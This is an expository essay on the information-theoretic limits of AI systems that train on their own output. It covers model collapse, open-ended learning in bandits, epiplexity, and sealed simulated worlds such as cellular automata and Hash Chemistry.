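Suppose a witness watches the toss of a fair coin and reports it correctly nine times out of ten. The toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the report carries roughly 0.53 bits of information about it. A second person, who did not see the coin, passes the report on, again correctly nine times out of ten. The second report matches the coin 82 per cent of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. However long the second person thinks about the witness's report, their account cannot carry more than 0.53 bits about the coin.

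The data processing inequality is the general rule. Write $X\to Y\to Z$ if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, as the second report depends on the coin only through the first. Then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y).$$

The proof is short. One can split the information that $Y$ and $Z$ together carry about $X$ in two ways:

$$I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z).$$

The bar means "for someone who already knows". A person who knows $Y$ learns nothing more about $X$ from $Z$, so $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ is zero. Since $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is never negative, $I(X;Z)$ cannot be larger than $I(X;Y)$.

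### A model that trains on its own output

Let $P_t$ be the state of a model after $t$ rounds of training, and let $X$ be any target it might learn about, such as Finnish grammar, the toxicity of some molecules or next year's prices. In each round the model generates a dataset $D_t$, and training on $D_t$ produces $P_{t+1}$. Both steps may use random numbers, but these have nothing to do with $X$. The new model therefore depends on $X$ only through the old one:

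$$X\to P_t\to D_t\to P_{t+1}.$$

Applying the inequality twice gives

$$I(P_{t+1};X)\le I(D_t;X)\le I(P_t;X).$$

In a closed loop, the model's information about $X$ cannot increase. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) derive this result in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* and call such a loop information-closed. They add that in practice the information falls, because each round trains on a limited sample and training is imperfect.

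Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, uses the same inequality and also gives a simpler argument. Training adjusts a language model's probabilities to match those of its training text. If the model wrote that text itself, the probabilities already match, so perfect training on an unlimited amount of its own output would not change it.

The inequality limits information, but a model can get better at a task without gaining any. Suppose a model answers a sum correctly four times in ten, and its other attempts are scattered over many different wrong answers. The right answer is its most common one, so if the model retrains on its most common answer, it will get the sum right every time. This improvement uses only information the model already had, and it stops once the model's answers all agree.

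Experiments show this kind of early gain, followed by a decline. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a loop in which one program writes mathematics problems and another answers each several times. The loop treats the most frequent answer as correct. They ran it for 15 rounds with a four-billion-parameter language model. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 41.6 per cent in round 2 to 43.0 per cent in round 4, then fell to 28.9 per cent by round 15. The model also lost variety. At least one of eight attempts was correct on 75 per cent of problems in round 4, but on only 56 per cent by round 15. Six methods they tested all improved, levelled off and then declined.

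To detect the turning point early, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on the text from one round and measured how much worse it predicted the text from the next. This is close to Hughes and colleagues' test of novelty, with the small model as the observer. The gap reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In a further comparison, continuing the loop after the gap reached zero lowered scores on a set of mathematics benchmarks by 2.3 points, while stopping then and adding outside data raised them by 2.1 points.

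### What opens the loop

The result for closed loops depends on assumptions that many real systems do not meet:

| What the result assumes | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| No data about the target enter after the start | Fresh data, or the original human data if the system keeps them and trains on them again |
| Only the model carries information about the target from one round to the next | Fixed rules, such as a game engine, a compiler or the physical laws in a simulator |
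| The model alone judges its products | An independent verifier, such as a proof checker, a test suite, an unchanging list of criteria or a person |
| Random numbers and training choices are unrelated to the target | Developers who run the loop several times and keep the version that does best on real tests |

Developers' choices can add outside information that is easy to overlook. For example, picking one of 16 runs by its score on real exam questions can add as many as 4 bits of information about the exam.

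Li and colleagues put all such influences into one variable, $S$, and obtain a new limit for each round:

$$I(P_{t+1};X)\le I(P_t;X)+I(S;X\mid P_t).$$

The added term is the information about the target that the outside signal provides and the model lacks. A proof checker that rejects a flawed proof may supply such information, though a single pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit. Random variation in the model's output carries no information about the target, but it helps by giving the checker different candidates to accept or reject.

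The signal has to be independent of the model as well as informative. In ongoing work, Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether replies met users' requirements. In one version, the judge had to guess the requirements from the conversation, and they retrained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them in each round, until it rejected nearly everything. They give no figures, so this is more an illustration than a test of how a loop can close again when its judge learns from its own verdicts.

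The limit for each round might suggest that a fixed judge or rulebook can contribute new information for ever. Applying the inequality to the whole run shows that it cannot. Every later model depends on $X$ only through the first model and the fixed signal, so for every $t$

$$I(P_t;X)\le I(P_0;X)+I(S;X\mid P_0).$$

A rulebook that takes a million bits to write down can therefore add at most a million bits of information over the life of the system. A judge that is a frozen copy of the first model adds none, though it may stop the system from drifting. To learn about an outside target indefinitely, the system would need a signal that keeps supplying new information.

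*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) found a similar pattern across 1,250 papers. Systems improved themselves most convincingly where they could use formal verifiers, and least convincingly where they had to rely on their own assessment. Nearly all the papers studied improvement against a fixed outside standard, so they provide little evidence about systems that also rewrite the standard. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their classification, which only one person checked, is approximate.

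### Zenil's claim, and what he has conceded

Zenil originally concluded from this that a system must degenerate as it comes to rely on its own output and its share of real data approaches zero, and that developers therefore cannot build general intelligence "in a closed box". AlphaZero's self-play in Go looks like a counterexample, but he replied that a game engine provides a perfect verifier and that none exists for language, reasoning or the physical world.

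In the revised version, he concedes that self-play has a stable external structure in the rules of the game and the condition for winning. This concession is important because a designer can put rules inside a sandbox before sealing it, so a system closed to the outside world can still learn from something other than its own outputs. Go also exposes a limitation of the mathematics. The rules of Go determine perfect play, so by Shannon's measure anyone who has the rules already has all the information about it. Whatever AlphaZero gained came from computation, which the measure doesn't count.

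The verifier does not have to be perfect. The limit that Li and colleagues derived requires only that the signal carry some information about the target, and they point out that a verifier's random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the model can learn to exploit them.

Zenil has withdrawn two other claims as too strong. The first was that a learner with a built-in preference for simple explanations would escape the data processing inequality. The inequality still applies because such a preference helps the learner choose between explanations of its evidence but adds no evidence. The second was that a dwindling share of real data always leads to collapse. Let $\alpha_t$ be the share of real data in round $t$. If each model learned its training mixture exactly, every round would multiply the gap between model and reality by $1-\alpha_t$.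 The gap would then shrink to zero as long as the shares add up to infinity, as the dwindling shares $1/2, 1/3, 1/4, \ldots$ do.

### Where model collapse stands

Model collapse is the deterioration of generative models when each generation trains on the output of the last. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the models lose rare events first. If one in every 1,000 sentences a model writes contains a certain idiom, there is a 37 per cent chance that a random sample of 1,000 sentences does not contain it. A model that trained on such a sample and reproduced its frequencies exactly would never use the idiom, and neither would any later model. Real models generalise from their data, so the loss is usually less abrupt.

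*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes two sources of error besides finite samples: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best model available. The review describes collapse as inevitable if no real data remain in training. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a simple statistical model, and derives a minimum amount of damage that grows with the square of the number of generations. Larger samples delay the damage but do not prevent it. How fast the damage grows is less certain than whether it grows, because in Zenil's analysis the variance grows only linearly with the number of rounds.

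Keeping real data in the mix makes a large difference, and Zenil's equation for the average of a model's output shows why. Let $e_t$ be the error in that average after $t$ rounds, $\alpha$ a constant share of real data, and $\xi_t$ a new random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$e_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,e_t+\xi_t.$$

With no real data, the errors add up and the variance of $e_t$ grows without limit. With a share $\alpha$ of real data, each round pulls the average back towards the truth, and the variance settles at $\sigma^2/(1-(1-\alpha)^2)$. This is about 50 times the variance from a single round if 1 per cent of the data are real, and about 5 times if 10 per cent are.

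The calculation helps to reconcile findings that seem to conflict. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, even 1 per cent of real data makes a qualitative difference, and in this equation it does keep drift from growing without limit. But the drift may still be too large for a useful model. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed proportions of real data are not enough, and that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That proof is about whether a model keeps improving with more data, which is a stricter test than whether it avoids getting worse. A model that discards all its real data is thus almost certain to collapse. Keeping enough real data can prevent this, but researchers disagree on how much is enough.

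A system can store its original human data inside the sandbox and train on them again in every round. This can prevent collapse even if no new real data arrive, but it does not make learning endless, because all the system's information about the outside must still come from that store. If $D_0$ is the store and the system has no other source, then $I(P_t;X)\le I(D_0;X)$ however long it runs.

*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) claims more generally that a loop needs a continuing supply of entropy from an external reservoir to remain stable, and that such a supply is almost sufficient. But stability doesn't ensure that the loop learns anything about the world, since a random number generator can supply unlimited entropy without providing any information about, for example, Finnish grammar.

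A model can still learn a lot from a fixed dataset, because its first pass extracts only part of the information there. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, shows that a model can improve its own pretraining by writing synthetic text from a fixed amount of human text, without help from a stronger model. The inequality allows this because the model is learning more of what its data already contain.

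*SCOPE* (2026) exploits the same gap in another way. One program reads a stored document and sets a task based on it, and a judge draws up marking criteria with the document to hand. A third program, the solver, sees only the task and has to find what it needs by searching. There is something to learn as long as the criteria depend on the document in ways the task does not give away:

$$I(G;d\mid q)=H(G\mid q)-H(G\mid q,d)>0,$$

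where $G$ stands for the criteria, $d$ for the document and $q$ for the task. As the solver improves, the first program has to find tasks that still leave such a gap. How long it can do so depends on how much the documents contain.

### Counting only useful information

So far the target has been something outside the system. A sealed system might instead go on learning about its own sealed world, and Zhu and Van Roy provide a way to measure that. They study bandits, simple environments named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. An unknown quantity $\theta$ determines how good each action is on average, which they write as $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for an action $A$. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward $\rho$ is the least information about $\theta$ that an action must reflect to earn it:

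$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A).$$

Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of eight doors. A contestant who guesses needs no information and wins an eighth of the prize on average. Winning every time requires 3 bits, enough to identify the right door, while winning half the time requires only about 0.6 bits. No strategy can use more than 3 bits, however long the game lasts.

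To follow an agent over time, Zhu and Van Roy take the bit-equivalent of its expected reward at each step and average over the first $T$ steps. If $b_k$ is the bit-equivalent at step $k$, the average is

$$\overline{B}_T=\frac{b_1+b_2+\dots+b_T}{T}.$$

They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to $T$. This definition makes open-endedness a property of the environment, and it requires the agent to keep acquiring information it needs to earn more. The data processing inequality applies here too. An agent's actions depend on $\theta$ only through its past actions and rewards, so $\overline{B}_T$ cannot exceed the information those contain.

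### Why ordinary bandits run out

Standard bandits fail this test for one of two reasons. In some, the agent has less and less left to learn. If a bandit has a fixed number of unknown quantities and ordinary noise in its rewards, the agent's information about them grows only with the logarithm of time, because each new measurement refines an estimate that is already good. Having infinitely many unknowns does not help if they matter less and less, as they do in the bandits commonly used to model smooth functions.

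In other bandits, the agent gets far more information than it can use. Suppose each slot machine in a row always pays its own fixed amount, which can be any number between 0 and 1. A single pull reveals a number with infinitely many decimal places, which is an infinite amount of information. But with 1,024 machines, the agent needs at most 10 bits to identify the best one, and the rest of the information doesn't increase its payout.

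Even an endless row of slot machines is not enough if their average payouts are independent and come from the same distribution. After a million pulls, the agent has tried at most a million machines. Only the best of them is useful, and naming it takes about 20 bits. Another million pulls would add at most one bit.

### The bandit that is never finished

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that passes the test, the "insatiable linear bandit". One can picture it as an endless row of switches. At each step the agent turns on a finite number of them, and its reward is the sum of their hidden values plus some noise. The values are independent draws from a bell curve with mean $-1$ and standard deviation 1:

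$$\theta_i\sim\mathcal{N}(-1,1),\qquad R_{t+1}=\sum_i \theta_i A_{t,i}+W_{t+1},$$

where $A_{t,i}$ is 1 if switch $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $W_{t+1}$ is the noise.

Only about 16 per cent of the switches help, so an agent that turns them on blindly loses reward. Once it knows which of the first $m$ switches help, it earns about $0.083m$ per step on average. In this bandit, unlike an endless row of slot machines, the agent can use all its discoveries at once, because every good switch adds to the total. Later switches are also worth as much as early ones, so new information does not lose value. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits. For reward to keep growing steadily, the amount of information must therefore do the same.

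The agent needs a suitable method as well as a suitable environment. With Thompson sampling, a standard method, the agent guesses a plausible value for every unknown and acts as if the guesses were true. Here it would guess that infinitely many untried switches are good and try to turn them all on. Restricting it to a fixed number of switches, $M$, makes the method workable but limits the useful information to $M$ bits. With the method that succeeds, the agent considers only the first few switches at first and extends the range in proportion to the time that has passed. Zhu and Van Roy had to choose this schedule by hand, which they consider a weakness.

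Endless learning does not require rewards that grow without limit. In one variant, the reward can never exceed 1, and each further step towards 1 requires more information. Putting numbers into the paper's bound shows that an agent in this variant can be within 0.0001 of the maximum reward after about 200 steps. The measure still counts that agent as learning endlessly, even though hardly anyone would care about the remaining improvement. The definition also covers only bandits, in which an action has no effect on the situation the agent faces next, and has yet to be extended to richer worlds.

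### A world that a billion bits describe

The two calculations that follow apply this theory to sealed worlds. They are not results from Zhu and Van Roy's paper.

Consider a sealed world that $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes, fix completely. These bits include its rules, its starting state and the seed of its random number generator, the number from which the program calculates all its apparently random events. The entropy of such a world is at most $10^9$ bits. No agent can have more information about it than that, so no agent's average bit-equivalent can exceed $10^9$ bits, and the world is not open-ended. A learner that gained 10 new bits a second would exhaust it in

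$$\frac{10^9\ \text{bits}}{10\ \text{bits per second}}=10^8\ \text{seconds}\approx 3.2\ \text{years}.$$

This figure is only an upper limit. Much of the billion bits may be useless to the agent, which would lower the limit. The calculation also ignores the time it takes to work out the consequences of known rules. The limit is easy to raise, however, because fifty years of learning at the same rate would need about 16 billion bits, which fit into 2 gigabytes. A finite description therefore rules out infinite open-endedness, but it doesn't prevent a run as long as an engineer is likely to want.

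### A sealed world that keeps making new facts

A world does not have to contain all its facts from the start. Suppose a program inside the sandbox simulates the row of switches. When the agent first turns on a switch, the program draws a random value, stores it in a table, and uses the stored value from then on.

An untouched switch affects nothing the agent observes, so the agent cannot tell whether the switch had a value before it was touched. Every sequence of actions and rewards has the same probability as in the original bandit. The proof that the insatiable bandit is open-ended therefore also applies to the sealed program, as long as the program never runs out of random numbers or memory.

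This is easy to check without noise. The agent can turn on one new switch at each step, see from the change in reward whether it helps, and keep it on only if it does. After $t$ steps it earns $0.083t-1$ on average, where the $-1$ is the expected loss from the switch it is currently trying. After 1,000 steps that is about 82. The bounds in Zhu and Van Roy imply that earning this much requires roughly 240 to 630 bits, and both figures grow in proportion to $t$. A real computer would have to round the stored values, which would change the numbers slightly but keep the growth linear.

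The same world also satisfies Hughes and colleagues' definition, at least for an observer with unlimited memory, if the agent's list of good and bad switches counts as its artifact. The series of lists is novel because lists from further in the future contain more switches that the observer has not seen, so they are harder to predict. It is also learnable because the observer can use each new list to predict part of every later one.

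The random numbers must be truly random. If a program calculated them all from a 256-bit seed, the row of switches would contain at most 256 bits of information, however long it was. A hardware generator that measures electrical noise avoids this limit. Although it is a physical device, it can be inside the sandbox, and its output contains no information about events outside.

Memory has to grow as long as learning continues. To supply 10 useful bits a second, the program would have to add about 16 switches a second. At 16 bits per stored value, the table would grow by about a gigabyte a year. The agent's record of good switches would grow too. Any particular computer eventually runs out of memory, and then the ceiling from the previous calculation applies again.

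A sealed world with unlimited memory and a source of randomness can therefore support endless learning, so the claim that such learning requires, in principle, contact with reality or human culture is false. The example does not affect the claim about human relevance, because the agent is learning only about the sandbox. The switch values are independent of Finnish grammar, toxic molecules and next year's prices, so the agent could study them for a thousand years and learn nothing about those subjects.

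Replacing the switches with randomly generated animals, languages or legal systems would make the world more interesting, but the agent would still be learning made-up facts. Designers could build more of reality into the generator, for example by having it produce molecules that obey real chemistry. The agent could then learn real chemistry, but only as much as the generator contained when the designers sealed it.

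## What computation can add inside a sealed world

A sealed generator holds a fixed amount of information, but working out everything that follows from it can take longer than anyone has. Shannon's measure doesn't count this work, and neither do the limits on closed loops, which use the same measure. By that standard, anyone who knows the axioms of geometry already knows every theorem that follows from them. The best case for closed systems is that real learners have limited time, so the consequences of rules they already know can surprise them as much as a report from outside.

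### Self-play in Go

The rules of Go fit on a page. Each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, which gives $3^{361}$, or about $10^{172}$, arrangements, though not all are legal. A short program could find perfect play by following every possible game to its end and working backwards, but no computer could finish running it.

AlphaZero improves by repeating a cycle. A neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. The program then uses the rules of the game to look ahead along the promising lines, which usually turns up a better move than the network's first guess. After playing a whole game against itself this way, the program trains the network to predict the moves that the look-ahead chose and the result of the game. The next look-ahead starts from a better network, which can now estimate quickly some of what previously took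 a long computation to find.

This self-play cycle uses no human games, so the strategies that surprised experts came from the rules and from computation. The weaknesses that amateurs later learned to exploit also follow from the rules, so self-play had not discovered everything that follows from them.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that the usual measures of information handle this kind of learning badly. The rules of chess take a few hundred bytes and AlphaZero's training method is a short program, but the resulting network has tens of millions of parameters. By Shannon's measure, the network has learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the computation itself created the information, if information is defined relative to how much the learner can compute. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon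 Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, are much more sceptical about closed loops, but they too accept that conservation of information only sets an upper limit. Within that limit, the search method affects how much information a learner with finite resources can extract.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It is the amount of structure that a learner with a given computing budget can extract from some data. The definition starts from the idea that a good model makes data shorter to describe. One first writes down the model, then whatever the model fails to predict. Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and let $|P|$ be the length of program $P$ in bits. The best program is

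$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}.$$

Its length is the epiplexity, $S_T(X)=|P^{*}|$. The part it leaves unpredicted is the time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^{*}(X)]$.

Suppose, for example, that a deterministic process has produced a million bits, and that only three programs are available to describe them:

| Program | Its length in bits | Bits left unpredicted | Total | Within the time limit? |
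|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | Yes |
| Recognises recurring patterns | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 | Yes |
| Simulates the process exactly | 300 | 0 | 300 | No |

Of the programs the learner has time to run, the second gives the shortest total description, so the data have an epiplexity of 50,000 bits. If the learner gets enough time to run the third program, the epiplexity drops to 300 bits. Structure in this sense depends on the learner as well as the data, much as novelty depends on the observer in Hughes and colleagues' definition.

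Epiplexity does not count scrambling as structure. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that, on standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that such a string has almost the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The endless row of switches may therefore not need truly random numbers. For an agent that cannot break the generator, a row calculated from a short seed works as well as a random one, because the agent still has to try each switch to find out whether it helps.

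Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up, over the course of training, how far a network's prediction error is above its final level. The total is small if the network learns everything at once or learns nothing, and large if the error keeps falling for a long time. The other method is slower and more rigorous, and measures how much a student network's predictions differ from those of the teacher network it learns from. The simpler estimate is usually several times higher, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

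### Three rules, eight bits each

Finzi and colleagues use elementary cellular automata in their main experiment. These are about as simple as a sealed world can be. Each is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of these three values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. The researchers trained language-model networks to take a row of 64 cells and predict its state 48 steps later.

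Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the networks quickly learned to predict perfectly, and there was little structure to find. Under rule 30 they made no progress because they could not distinguish the output from pure noise. Under rule 54 the error fell slowly and kept falling as computation increased, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost the same length and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much structure that the networks could learn. This is good evidence that computation can produce learnable structure from a tiny description. However, a designer who seals a world and lets it run may well get one like rule 15 or rule 30, where a learner would find little to learn.

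A learner may even need a longer program than the one that produced its data. In another experiment, networks had to predict four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The networks had to work out which hidden values fitted the part of the outcome they had already seen, which the program that made the data never had to do. Readers of a murder mystery similarly have to deduce who did it, while the author decided. As more cells were hidden, estimated epiplexity rose and the computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially.

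But more computation doesn't always yield more structure. When Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict rule 54 directly over 64 steps, the networks at first extracted more structure as the compute budget grew. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning to recognise moving patterns and what happens when these collide. Past a certain budget, a second kind of network, which writes out intermediate rows before the answer, became the better choice. The estimated epiplexity then fell abruptly, probably because this network had learned the short rule and was applying it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues consider this unusual, and expect natural data to yield more structure as budgets grow. But one would expect it in a sealed world with simple rules, so a more powerful learner might extract less structure from such a world than a weaker one would.

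Access to the source code could have the same effect. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that a model can learn from a deterministic simulator of financial crises only because it has to discover the simulator's regularities from the output. If the model receives the code, the epiplexity of the output can collapse. The rule 54 result suggests that this depends on whether the learner has enough compute to run the code.

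Finzi and colleagues prove that, given standard cryptographic assumptions, the epiplexity (a measure of structure) of some sources grows without limit as their output gets longer. But they guarantee only logarithmic growth, so going from a million bits of output to a trillion only doubles the guaranteed amount. They also do not construct such a source. The experiments suggest that sources with much more structure exist, but no one has yet proved that a sealed world can keep supplying structure at a useful rate.

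### Why self-play between language models stalls

Language models that set each other problems have been much less successful than AlphaZero. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, use epiplexity to explain why. They study loops in which one model proposes tasks, solves them and checks the answers. Such loops often stop improving within a few rounds. In one system, the proposer drifted towards asking for programs that return their input unchanged. Based on experiments with a self-play coding task, Liu and colleagues argue that a loop can keep improving only if each round's data contain more learnable structure than the last round's.

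They think this is possible because some tasks are easier to set and check than to solve. A program can multiply two prime numbers, set the product as a factoring task, and check the answer with a single multiplication. Longer primes make harder tasks, so a sealed proposer need never run out. But tasks far beyond the solver's ability look like noise to it, as rule 30 did to the networks, so the proposer has to keep the difficulty just ahead of that ability.

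Liu and colleagues set three conditions for lasting progress. Improvements in solving must feed back into proposing and checking, the model's size or thinking time must grow, and the system must seek out information from outside. A designer could meet the first two inside a sandbox. They justify the third by arguing that a fixed dataset contains finite information, but the rules of Go also contain finite information, and programs have learned to play well from them through self-play. Their argument is stronger for tasks whose answers depend on facts about the world, because thinking longer will not reveal facts that the dataset leaves undetermined. In mathematics or coding, where the checker can be a fixed program, a plateau could just as well be due to a poor proposer or a model that is too small.

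### Must a finite world repeat itself?

Another objection to closed systems is that a finite deterministic world must eventually repeat. A world of $n$ binary cells has $2^n$ possible states. After at most $2^n$ steps it must return to an earlier state, and because the rules are fixed, the same sequence of states will follow again. Researchers call this limit the Poincaré recurrence time.

The argument is correct, but the limit is very far away. For 300 cells, which take up less than 38 bytes of memory,

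$$2^{300}\approx 2\times 10^{90}.$$

A computer that ran a billion billion steps a second would need about $5\times10^{54}$ times the age of the universe to go through every state of a world with 300 two-state cells. Most worlds repeat before visiting every state. If each state's successor were chosen at random, a 300-cell world would run for about $2\times10^{45}$ steps on average before repeating, which would still take the same computer four billion times the age of the universe. Simple rules often repeat much sooner, and some freeze after a few steps, so the length of the cycle depends much more on the rule than on the number of cells.

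Avoiding repetition is also a poor sign of novelty. A 300-bit counter that goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on passes through all its states before it repeats, but an observer can predict all of them after seeing the first few.

### Organisms that outlast their own recurrence time

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) bases a definition of open-endedness on recurrence. The paper divides a system into an "organism" and an "environment". The organism shows unbounded evolution if its states, or the rules that govern it, take longer to repeat than the recurrence time of an isolated system of the same size. It shows innovation if no isolated system with a fixed rule could have produced its sequence of states. It must show both to count as open-ended.

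Adams and colleagues tested this with cellular automata. The organisms were three to seven cells wide and changed their rules as they ran, always choosing from the same 256. The team compared three ways of changing the rule. In the first, the program counts how often each pattern of three neighbouring cells occurs in the organism and in the environment. If a pattern is present in the organism and at least as common there as in the environment, the program reverses the organism's rule for that pattern. The new rule depends on the organism's state and current rule as well as on the environment. In the second, the organism copies its rule from the eight cells of its environment. In the third, each bit of the rule flips at random with a probability of one half at every step.

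The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both conditions:

| Width of organism | Rule depends on organism and equally wide environment | Same, with environment 2.5 times as wide | Rule copied from environment | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

Copying the environment worked best for the smallest organisms but hardly at all for the largest. Random changes did even worse, and all those runs ended with the cells alternating between all 0s and all 1s. Only the first method still worked reasonably well for larger organisms, and it improved when the environment was larger. Adams and colleagues conclude that the most promising route to open-ended evolution combines dynamics that depend on the organism's own state with openness to an environment.

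Isolated systems score zero in this study only because the definition rules them out, so no experiment could have found one that passes. Except in the runs with random changes, the environment was itself a cellular automaton with a fixed rule, running on the same computer. If the organism has four cells and the environment has ten, and eight more bits record the organism's current rule, then 22 bits describe the pair, which must repeat within $2^{22}$, or about four million, steps. The organism counts as unbounded once it goes more than 16 steps without repeating, so it can be open-ended by this definition while the sealed simulation that contains it is not.

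The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a system needs outside reality. It suggests that a system does better when one part can respond to another, larger part, and a designer can arrange this by adding memory. To test whether reality is a better environment than a simulation, Adams and colleagues would have had to connect some organisms to real measurements and compare them with the rest.

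### Undecidability in Boolean networks

Other researchers look for open-endedness in processes whose outcome no general method can predict. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. No algorithm can do this. If a sealed world can run any program and has unlimited memory, some questions about its future are undecidable in the same sense, and an observer may have no better option than to watch. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that open-ended evolution requires undecidability in a class of systems with infinitely many states. Such a proof would not show that undecidability is enough to produce anything interesting.

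López-Díaz and colleagues ran their own experiments on random Boolean networks, in which each node is on or off and a fixed table sets its next value from its inputs. They generated 1,000 networks of 100 nodes for each level of connectivity and ran each one for a million steps. They scored the runs with a new measure, $\Omega$, which is high if a network keeps moving between several long-lasting cycles and zero if it settles into one cycle or wanders without ever repeating.

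Ordinary deterministic networks scored close to zero because each soon settled into a single cycle. López-Díaz and colleagues then added mechanisms inspired by non-classical logics, and occasional random switches between sets of rules. In uniform networks with few connections, switching between rule sets scored highest. With many connections, the best mechanism was "modal" gating, in which some table entries become conditions that a node's surroundings must meet. When the researchers made the wiring uneven and updated the nodes at irregular times, switching lost its advantage, but modal gating still did well in densely connected networks. Constant random mutation of the tables did badly throughout.

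The link with undecidability is loose. A deterministic network of 100 nodes has $2^{100}$ states, so someone with enough time could decide everything about it by running it until it repeats. López-Díaz and colleagues call their mechanisms "undecidability-adjacent", and all of them work by adding chance. Their main comparison also uses the best-scoring settings for each mechanism, which favours mechanisms with more settings to adjust. Adams and colleagues look for systems that do not repeat, whereas $\Omega$ is higher for systems that return to several cycles, so a high score on one test is little evidence of a high score on the other. In both studies, a fixed rule applied to a small isolated system soon stopped producing anything new, and a suitable source of variation from inside the computer delayed this.

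### Hash Chemistry

The systems described so far have a fixed number of cells or nodes. Hash Chemistry, a family of artificial-life models, lets the evolving things grow. *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018) introduced the first version, in which particles of different types move in a flat space. The program repeatedly picks a group of neighbouring particles and computes its hash, a seemingly arbitrary number that a fixed function derives from the group's composition. The group copies itself, survives or dies depending on this number.

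A hash function accepts input of any length, so the same short program can score a single particle or a group of a thousand. The number of possible groups grows very fast with their size. 1,000 types of particle can form 500,500 pairs and about 167 million groups of three. No matter how good the best group so far is, a larger one could score higher. The "cardinality leap" in the title is this jump in the number of possibilities when small things combine into larger ones.

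In the first model, larger groups did evolve, and control experiments indicated that selection was responsible. But the model was slow, and complexity grew only to a limited extent. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (2024) removed space and made randomly chosen groups compete in pairs. This led to much stronger growth but reduced diversity, because the highest-scoring groups soon took over. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, review the whole family of models and describe this growth as unbounded, though any run can only show that growth had not levelled off by the end.

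The latest version puts the competition on a grid, where each evolving thing is a connected pattern of cells. The pattern with the higher hash copies itself, with mutations, into the loser's place. Horiguchi and Sayama ran it on a grid of 100 by 100 cells for 2,000 steps, 30 times for each combination of two settings. They recorded how many runs led to a growing population, the size of the patterns that copied themselves near the end, and the number of different patterns that had appeared. Restricting competition to nearby patterns tended to produce larger ones. Variety was greatest when about 40 per cent of contests depended on the particular pairing, so that a pattern could beat one rival and lose to another. When every contest worked that way, patterns stayed small and simple.

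These worlds receive nothing from outside after they start, yet they keep producing new and often larger patterns, at least for a while. They are a reasonable counterexample to the idea that closed evolutionary systems always stall early. But size is a doubtful measure of complexity. Horiguchi and Sayama found that huge patterns could suddenly take over the model on much larger grids. This happens partly because the program chooses competitors by picking occupied cells at random, so a pattern with more cells gets more chances to compete.

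### Structure that is no use to anyone

An observer can also learn little from the hash function. It is meant to give similar groups unrelated scores, so knowing that one pattern beat another doesn't help to predict the next pattern's score. An observer can see which patterns are common and what they descend from, but there is no deeper reason for a pattern's high score. In Go, by contrast, a player who understands why one move was strong will often recognise a strong move in another position.

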